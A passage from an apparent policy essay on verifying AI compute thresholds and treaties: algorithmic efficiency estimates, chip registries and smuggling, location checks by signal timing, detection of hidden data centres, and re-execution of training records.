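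Experiments have given lower figures than these surveys of existing models. Patel and Han combined recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year. Over the whole period, better data alone gave a 12× gain and better recipes alone gave 3.7×. Together they gave about 15×, far less than the 44× expected from multiplying the two. Gundlach and colleagues also combined several improvements and measured a total gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A verifier therefore can't work out a model's effective compute by listing the innovations it uses and multiplying their published gains.

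Both experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and neither included post-training. Gundlach and colleagues got about 2.1× a year when they extrapolated their results to the scale of large models in 2023, but that scale was several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10× a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It calls the evidence shoddy, which seems fair. Most of the estimates put the fall at several-fold a year, and they support little more precision than that.

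### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, so a legislature sets its threshold there. After two years, reaching the same ability takes 10^26 FLOP divided by the square of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time on the 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 293 days |
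| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 33 days |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 days |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 27 hours |
| 60× (MIRI, weighted average) | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 hours |

At 3× a year, the model would still be just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but far below California's. At 6×, it would be below both. At 60×, it would be below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and three H100s could train it in the original 293 days.

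The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it assumes that the fastest average in the MIRI post applies to this particular ability and continues for two years. The Epoch AI essay gives a good reason to doubt even slower rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs look fairly similar. But the threshold has a problem even without such an extreme assumption, because at 3× a year the required compute falls by nine tenths in a little over two years, which is less time than some legislatures take to pass a law.

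Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that as algorithms improve, parties to a treaty banning training above a threshold would have to keep lowering the threshold, and clusters too small to monitor would start to matter. Barnett expects that a restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research to slow algorithmic progress. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track and interview them. This would be intrusive, and it would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

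### Gains outside the training count

Some of the improvement comes from steps that add little or nothing to a model's training total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements, including fine-tuning, can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's table lists individual post-training innovations at 5× to 30×. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving the compute for such work out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much as pre-training. That reason is weaker now because reinforcement learning can use far more compute than early fine-tuning did, and Patel and Han attribute a large share of the last two years' gains to it.

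A model can also do better by working longer on each question, as reasoning models do when they write out many intermediate steps before answering. The Epoch AI essay estimates that the first reasoning models gained roughly as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. If the example model, trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, gained this much, it would perform like a model trained with almost 10^26. The training count would include the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, but not the extra operations it used to answer customers.

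The operator pays for those operations each time someone asks a question, so longer inference costs most when many people use the model. Someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example to plan an attack, may not mind the expense. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference could make it necessary to monitor inference as well as training. If that much inference required a large cluster, the monitoring that already covered such clusters might be enough.

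The efficiency gain from distillation depends on whether the teacher model's training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the compute that had gone into the teacher. It looks more than 30 times as efficient if only its own training is counted, but training both models took about 3% more compute than training the teacher alone.

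Distillation lets a developer reach existing abilities with less compute but does not open up higher ones, according to the Epoch AI essay, so the choice of yearly rate depends on what a government is worried about. If it is worried about existing abilities spreading, it should plan for catch-up rates, because the models to distil from already exist and many people can query them. If it wants to know when someone could pass the present frontier with a run below the threshold, an estimate that leaves out distilled models seems more relevant. A treaty that stopped everyone at today's frontier would probably slow catch-up too, once developers had learnt what they could from existing models.

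### Why no meter can read it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that an H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Better versions might one day give a verifier a trustworthy total, but they could not measure effective compute, because chips do the same arithmetic on good data as on bad. In Patel and Han's experiment, changing the data changed effective compute by a factor of 12, but a counter would have shown the same total before and after.

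A verifier who still wanted to measure effective compute would need a reference, presumably a published training recipe and data set from an agreed date. It would use this recipe to train several models with different amounts of compute, test each one, and plot performance against compute. It would then give the operator's finished model the same test and read off the curve how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same score.

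For a large model, the last step requires a lot of guesswork. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours on one H100. To assess a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to extend such a curve a millionfold or do much larger reference runs. Loss is the smoothest quantity to extrapolate, but it doesn't fairly compare models that learnt from different data, so Patel and Han used tests instead.

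The operator could also lower a model's test scores on purpose, by training it to fail the chosen tests or submitting it without the prompts and tools that bring out its best work. To guard against this, the verifier would want the loss curves and copies of the model saved during training. A model whose loss improved steadily while its test scores stayed flat would deserve a closer look. The verifier would also want the training code and a sample of the data, to repeat the training at a small scale and check whether the operator had distilled another model. These materials are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival state that received the code would learn how to train the model. Heim and Koessler warn that even publishing the effective compute could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition.

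Once the reference curve exists, the test score alone determines the effective compute, and the number of operations the operator used has no effect on it. A limit on effective compute is therefore a limit on test performance in different units. Heim and Koessler similarly say that the metric tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. They advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, though they think a standard version could one day serve as a kind of GDP per head for AI.

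They consider it more suitable for use inside companies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Doubling both training compute and efficiency would have been enough to require new tests. Anthropic could make the estimate because it had its own code, loss curves and models, and an error would only have meant testing somewhat too early or too late. The policy also put post-training progress at 3× a year, but as the Epoch AI essay notes, Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it. Such a figure may be good enough for scheduling tests, but a company accused of breaking the law could easily challenge it.

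### Hooker's objection and the first filter

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who report her argument, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but think she misunderstands what the thresholds are for.

In their view, a threshold should be only a first filter. A developer that crosses it has to notify the regulator and examine its model, and the results determine which safeguards are necessary. The first filter needs a measure that is cheap, that the developer can estimate before training begins, and that an outsider can check. Training compute meets these conditions better than the alternatives. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but a developer can't run them until a model exists, and they are easier to manipulate.

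Using compute only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it is a crude proxy. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the only consequence is that its developer runs some unnecessary tests. The answer is less convincing on obsolescence, because models below the threshold never get the second-stage tests. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that regulators should update the threshold. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a regulator could probably keep up. At 16× a year, a threshold that was right in January would be 16 times too high by the next January.

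Their defence also depends on a second stage. In the treaty that Barnett describes, crossing the threshold is itself the breach, and training below it is allowed. A dangerous model trained with a tenth of the permitted compute would therefore be legal. This makes Hooker's worry about obsolescence more serious for a treaty cap than for the European or Californian laws.

### Other ways to write the rule

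If the threshold is a fixed number of operations, developers know in advance whether a training run will exceed it, and the verifier has only one quantity to check. But the threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, and the usual remedy is to revise it periodically. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect technical developments such as algorithmic improvements, though Ansari points out that it has no formula for doing so. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues also argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that any threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it.

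Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of ability should fall as methods improve. One meant to cover the most advanced models should rise, since the compute used in frontier training has grown about fourfold a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that followed the frontier would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold that followed a fixed ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period, more than a hundred times lower. The AI Act refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving target. That reading supports raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

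Heim and Koessler add that the efficiency rate sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may learn to defend itself against a given ability, or experience may show that models at that level are fairly safe. Lowering the threshold also brings in startups and universities, which a regulator then has to supervise. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months. A domestic agency could do this, but rival states might struggle to agree on changes even once a year, because each revision would affect their developers differently.

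A treaty could avoid repeated negotiation by lowering the threshold by a set factor every year. The parties would have to choose the factor from the estimates above, and an error would compound. Suppose the threshold and the compute needed for the dangerous ability both start at 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold falls 3× a year and the compute needed falls 6×. After two years, developers could reach the ability with a quarter of the permitted compute, and after four years with a sixteenth. If the parties instead chose 60× and the true rate was 3×, the threshold after two years would be 400 times lower than necessary, and the building would cross it in two hours. A moderate yearly reduction with a scheduled review seems better than either a fixed threshold or a fast automatic decline, because the review limits how long a forecast error can grow.

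The threshold could instead be set relative to the training compute of the largest known model, for example at a tenth of it. This needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, but it requires an honest figure for that model's compute. The threshold would also rise whenever someone trained a model with more compute, so it would not work as a cap.

A capability test addresses the danger more directly. The rule might apply to any model that can find serious software vulnerabilities without help, however many operations were used to train it. It would then cover such a model even if the ability came from better algorithms, distillation or longer inference, provided the testers allow enough time and suitable tools. But a poor result doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the score a lot, and developers can choose or game the tests. Above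 all, the test comes too late if the rule is meant to prevent such a model from being trained. It works better as a second stage after a compute filter, as Heim and Koessler propose.

A legislature can also consider the developer's size or spending. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. On the 10,000 H100s, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so the bill would not have covered the run if a chip-hour cost less than about $1.42, even though cheaper chips would not make the model less dangerous. California's SB 53 has no cost test for models, but it reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act allows officials to consider a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the market if the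 model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Auditors can check revenue and spending from ordinary accounts, and a large company stays covered however efficient its methods become. Company size is therefore a useful additional test in domestic law, where it also spares small firms. A size test would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and it would need rules on affiliates to stop a large company from moving its training to a subsidiary. It has little value between states, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its government can keep the budget secret.

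## Finding the data centres and accounting for the chips

The operator of the 10,000 H100s has declared its building, so inspectors know where to go, but they do not know whether this operator or anyone else has more chips in an undeclared building.

To find out, a verifier would ask owners to declare the chips they already have and enter those chips in a registry. It would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, check from time to time that registered chips are still in the right place, and search for anything the declarations left out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide enforcement into three sub-problems:

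- preventing escape, which means stopping chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. Inspectors who control a building can cut its power if all else fails, and this works as well for ten chips as for 10,000. Chip factories are few and enormous. But a smaller hidden data centre is harder to recognise, and more buildings could contain one. The ranking covers only technical difficulty, not legal and commercial obstacles, and it doesn't consider how rival states would check each other's domestic enforcement.

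### Declarations and the registry

A registry entry would give a chip's serial number, type, owner and address. Ideally the chip would also hold a secret cryptographic key, so it could sign messages that no other device could forge. Owners would report every sale, move and breakdown.

The verifier can compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. The number of chips made, minus those declared and those destroyed, should be zero. Epoch AI has tried to do part of this calculation from public information. According to its figures, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, manufacturers had made 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million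 chips unaccounted for. That many chips would fill a hundred buildings like the example, though they are probably spread among many owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, or about three million. It searched only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government that can demand sales and tax records should find a much larger share. But even a count accurate to within 1% would leave about 200,000 chips in doubt, twenty times as many as the example building holds.

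Some owners will also have good reasons to declare fewer chips than they have. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and that they may refuse to declare chips held in military data centres. Smuggled chips may have no formal records.

False reports of broken chips are a smaller problem, but they add up. If the operator wrote off 3% of its original 10,000 chips each year and secretly kept them, it would have 900 undeclared working chips after three years. The registry should therefore require owners to hand in broken chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

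### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC, which also dominates the packaging that joins chips to their memory, Koopmanschap and Barten point to three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Each AI chip needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could check the number of finished chips against the memory makers' deliveries.

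In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow every chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. By default, governments don't let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the scheme, and they halt production at any factory inspectors can't track. China would find the last condition hard to accept, since it would have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors or close them. Secret factories are less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible, and they expect even a simpler one to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

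Chips are probably most at risk of diversion between the factory and the data centre. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse.

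US authorities have tried a cheaper version by secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate is little use once the servers are unpacked. A registry would require someone to check serial numbers at every handover, and the seller to remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms that they arrived.

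### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed gives some idea of how many chips a registry might miss. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 buildings like the example.

The court cases involve fewer chips but give details of how the smugglers worked. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes a Texas ring that allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips. The US Justice Department has also charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with sending $510 million worth of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial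 numbers. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

The largest sums come from cases that are recent or still developing. A New York broker pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion in Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed allegedly helped send at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

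In the Taiwanese case, a server cost about $540,000. At that price, with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 7,500 chips and $2.5 billion about 37,000. The first batch would fill three quarters of the example building, and the second almost four such buildings. These conversions are rough because prices differ between models, and adding the sums together would be a mistake because some of the cases may overlap.

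Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor" and says that the diversion in recent court cases is less than half of one percent. The Vanguard USA does not specify what this is a percentage of. If it were the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, half of one percent would be about 100,000 chips. As Nvidia argues, this is small compared with the computing that China already has legally, but it would be enough for ten hidden buildings of 10,000 chips each, which a verifier would have to worry about.

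Court cases also include only the smugglers who got caught. Feldgoise says the hidden part of the trade could be 50% or 90% of the total, which would make the total twice or ten times what investigators have found. Investigators may be able to find some of the hidden part by looking for the chips buyers are using. Lava, a security firm, found 4,724 Nvidia chips by reading monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet at Chinese network addresses. The chips included 32 B300s, a recent model subject to strict export licensing. Lava warned that the chips might be in another country, because traffic can pass through China on its way elsewhere.

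A treaty might curb chip smuggling better than export controls have. Chinese law doesn't stop local vendors from selling the chips once they arrive, according to GZERO Media. A government that had joined a treaty would have to act against such sales, but it could help the smugglers instead if it wanted to cheat.

### Locating a chip by timing its signals

Once a chip is in the registry, the verifier can check roughly where it is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Nothing travels faster than light, so

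distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 km. Timing from several servers gives several circles on the map, and the chip must be where they overlap.

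An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 4,000 km from Singapore, therefore could not answer a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds.

The accuracy depends mostly on how well the verifier knows the other causes of delay. Each unexplained millisecond, whether from the chip, the network equipment or a roundabout cable route, adds about 100 km to the radius. The method can therefore distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but probably not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which is just across the border, and certainly not the declared building from a warehouse across the road.

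*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that location verification is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. It also finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central registry.

The method fails if someone can copy a chip's secret key. A small device near the trusted server could then respond in the chip's place while the chip was used in another country. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot reply, and the verifier can't tell from the missing reply whether the chip is broken, in storage or smuggled. The owner would have to produce the chip, or an inspector would have to look for it.

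CSET's researchers compared signal timing with GPS, estimates from network connections, inventory software, and inspections done in person, by video and by mail. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and in-person inspections met all four criteria, as Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's interview. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

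In the example building, signal timing could show that the registered H100s were still in the right part of the world, and an inspector could then check their serial numbers. Neither check would show who was using the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair criticism of relying on location checks alone, but a verifier still has to know where the chips are before it can check what they do.

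### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the bill had not passed, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

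The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also lets the department choose the mechanism, and the options include signal timing and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, or the operator can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could address it in the detailed rules.

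The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have said otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

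On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses server data and signal delays to assess where chips are, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

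This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would catch a determined smuggler. The customer has to install it, and Nvidia has given no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only if the chip is from a generation newer than the H100, so reports from the example building would lack that protection. Nvidia also plans inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

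Even if the bill passes, it will provide only part of what a treaty would need. It covers chips that leave the United States or move within foreign countries, so the example building would be exempt if it were in Texas. It also would not let officials switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year, which would require operators to hold a licence for each advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

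### Searching for undeclared buildings

If an operator never registered its chips, the verifier has to look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. The table combines their figures with the time each facility would need to reach the EU's threshold.

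| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 293 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling equipment that is rare on buildings that small. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same type of chiller as a hotel, hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

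The 10 MW limit comes from a single small study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range or outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller facilities might be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may already be able to detect them.

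Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which tend to draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, though, and US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. A utility would notice a 10 MW customer, but it would need other evidence to know that the customer was training AI. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can forbid, and an operator with its own generators would not appear in the records.

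If the example building were undeclared and its operator had done nothing to disguise it, a satellite search would probably find it, although at roughly 10 MW it is close to the smallest size such a search can detect. To hide it, the operator could instead put the chips inside a factory that already had cooling towers and a large electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if their owners actively conceal them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

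Satellites and electricity records would probably both miss a building with only 1,000 H100s. Whether this matters depends on the training limit. The treaty proposal that Barnett's analysis builds on would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 29 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same chips about 80 years. The stricter proposal would also monitor every cluster above 16 H100s. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so the proposal would have to rely on declarations, chip records and informants.

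If the verifier succeeded in tracking new chips, the search for hidden data centres would become less important over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that detection would then be necessary only when the agreement began, because no more chips could reach hidden sites. The hidden stock would shrink as chips broke, but better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more, so the verifier could not just wait for them to wear out.

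### Training spread over many sites

An operator could avoid having a large building by dividing the work among many small ones. In a method called distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose ten sites with 1,000 H100s each train the 300-billion-parameter model. A full set of weight changes is about 600 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the sites exchanged it every eight seconds, each would need a connection of about 600 gigabits per second. If they exchanged it once an hour, each would need about 1.3 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can provide. Compressing the data would reduce the traffic further. The resulting model may be somewhat worse than one trained at a single site.

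If an operator split a training run using 10,000 chips across ten sites, each site would draw about 1 MW, and a satellite search would probably miss all ten. But the operator would still have to get 10,000 chips past a registry, which is no easier for ten buildings than for one. Distributed training therefore weakens the search for buildings much more than the accounting for chips. It does the most harm where an agreement leaves small clusters unmonitored, because an operator could then combine many clusters that are each legal.

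One of several possible responses Barnett lists is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so that a large model doesn't fit. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the example model would need 4.8 terabytes, or the memory of 60 H100s. Sixteen H100s have only about 1.3 terabytes. The operator could split the model itself among several clusters, but the clusters would then have to exchange data constantly. The rule would also have to count the ordinary memory in the servers.

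If a memory limit were not enough, the parties could shrink the permitted clusters, though they would then have more owners to supervise. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, such as large transfers among the same sites every hour, although Barnett expects a competent adversary might disguise them. The remaining option is for intelligence agencies to look for such operations directly, probably relying a good deal on people who knew about them.

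### Whistleblowers and interviews

A hidden data centre needs people to build it, supply it, maintain it and run the training, and one of them may be willing to disclose it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other intelligence gathered from people.

An informant's tip can be more useful than satellite images because it may give an address. Searching satellite images for one building with 1,000 H100s might be hopeless, but an inspector with the address could quickly confirm what the building was used for. Informants can also report things no outside sensor would detect, such as a false entry in the registry or a plan to show inspectors dummy servers.

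Interviews work best when inspectors can compare the answers with other evidence. They might ask technicians and managers separately how many servers they installed, then check the answers against payrolls and delivery notes. Barnett adds that there are so few leading researchers that a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Researchers could evade the interviews by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate.

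Human sources also become less reliable as facilities shrink, because fewer people know about them. An electrician may know only that a building uses a lot of power. Some informants will be wrong, and a few may lie to damage a rival or a former employer. Inspectors can be dishonest too. According to GZERO Media, US prosecutors have accused some of the people who checked Nvidia servers of conspiring with smugglers.

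Someone who reports a secret military project in an authoritarian state takes a much greater risk than an employee with legal protection, and may have nobody safe to tell. Even a reliable tip would be of limited use unless the agreement let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. A government might refuse to let inspectors into a military base even if it held no AI chips.

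## Checking the work that a data centre declares

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips were used for. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s declares that it trained its 300-billion-parameter model for 30 days, using just under 10^25 FLOP. The verifier has to find out whether the declaration is true, and the operator will want to prove it without handing over the weights, code or data.

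### From the chip's log to the re-run

Several proposals build on the protocol in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this protocol, chips record snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer keeps enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots. The chip supply is also monitored so that nobody can amass untracked chips. A registry would provide this monitoring.

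1. At moments the operator can't predict, the firmware in each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory. It stores only a hash of them, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes and from which nobody can recover the weights. The chip adds the time and signs the hash with its secret key.
2. During training, the developer saves the code, the settings, the random seeds, the data in the order the model processed it, and regular checkpoints (complete copies of the weights and of anything else it would need to resume training). It sends the verifier hashes of this material straight away, so it can't rewrite the record later.
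3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. For every hash they find, the developer has to produce the matching weights and show where in a declared run they came from. If it can't, the chip was holding weights that the developer did not declare.
4. The verifier picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. This is called re-execution.

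Training the example model takes the memory of at least 60 H100s, so each chip's snapshot covers only a small piece of the model. The record has to state which chip held which piece. The developer also has to save the exact weights behind each snapshot, because if it recreated them later and one weight differed in its last digit, the hash would not match.

With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 30-day run has 4,320 segments. Re-running 59 of them would take the whole building just under ten hours, or 1.4% of the original training time. A separate cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about four days. Storage may be the bigger burden, because each checkpoint takes up to 4.8 terabytes and the full set could reach about 21,000 terabytes.

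*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking the training runs behind scientific results, reduces the storage needed for checkpoints. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist combines the hashes of all the checkpoints into a single value, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. Developers of large language models may make only one or two passes through their data, so they would have to divide the run into shorter periods and have the verifier draw segments after each one.

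A verifier using Proof-of-Learning, the method Shavit's protocol adapts, can re-run a sample of the training instead of all of it. *PoTS* (2025) therefore seems to go too far in calling the method impractical for large language models because it requires full retraining. But even a sample takes a lot of computation for the largest runs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that a verifier can check in a single pass with much less work than a full re-run, though the work still grows in proportion to the length of the training.

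### What a match proves

If a segment matches, the declared code and data turn the earlier checkpoint into the later one. The verifier can also calculate the number of operations from the code and data, so it doesn't need the operator's estimate of utilisation. But a match doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else that month, or that the training was legal.

Even an honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Chips round the result of each addition, and they may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so small differences appear and can grow as training continues. The verifier must accept results within some tolerance, which it can set by repeating honest segments and measuring how much they vary. An operator could deviate slightly in every segment and still pass. These deviations probably matter less for a compute threshold than for a rule about content, because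 a small deviation might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model but is unlikely to conceal a large amount of extra training.

A more serious difficulty is that the developer may never have done the declared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier must establish both that the declared work reproduces the claimed results and that a developer couldn't feasibly write a passing declaration without doing the work. Re-execution alone can't establish the second.

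A developer could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file instead of calculating updates. When the verifier re-ran this code, the result would match the declared weights exactly. To prevent this, the verifier could run the training loop itself, let the developer's code supply only certain parts of it, and check that every change to the weights has the form of a normal training update.

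A developer could also secretly train a model for weeks, then insert the result into the record of a much shorter run. Only one of the 4,320 segments would contain the jump in the model's weights, and a random sample of 59 would have about a 1.4% chance of including it. A better defence is to check every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as measuring how far the weights moved between checkpoints.

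A third trick would be to choose the starting weights or the order of the data so that the run ends at a particular result. The verifier could require both to be set by random numbers that neither side controls. It could also test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the model has just processed, as a genuine checkpoint should.

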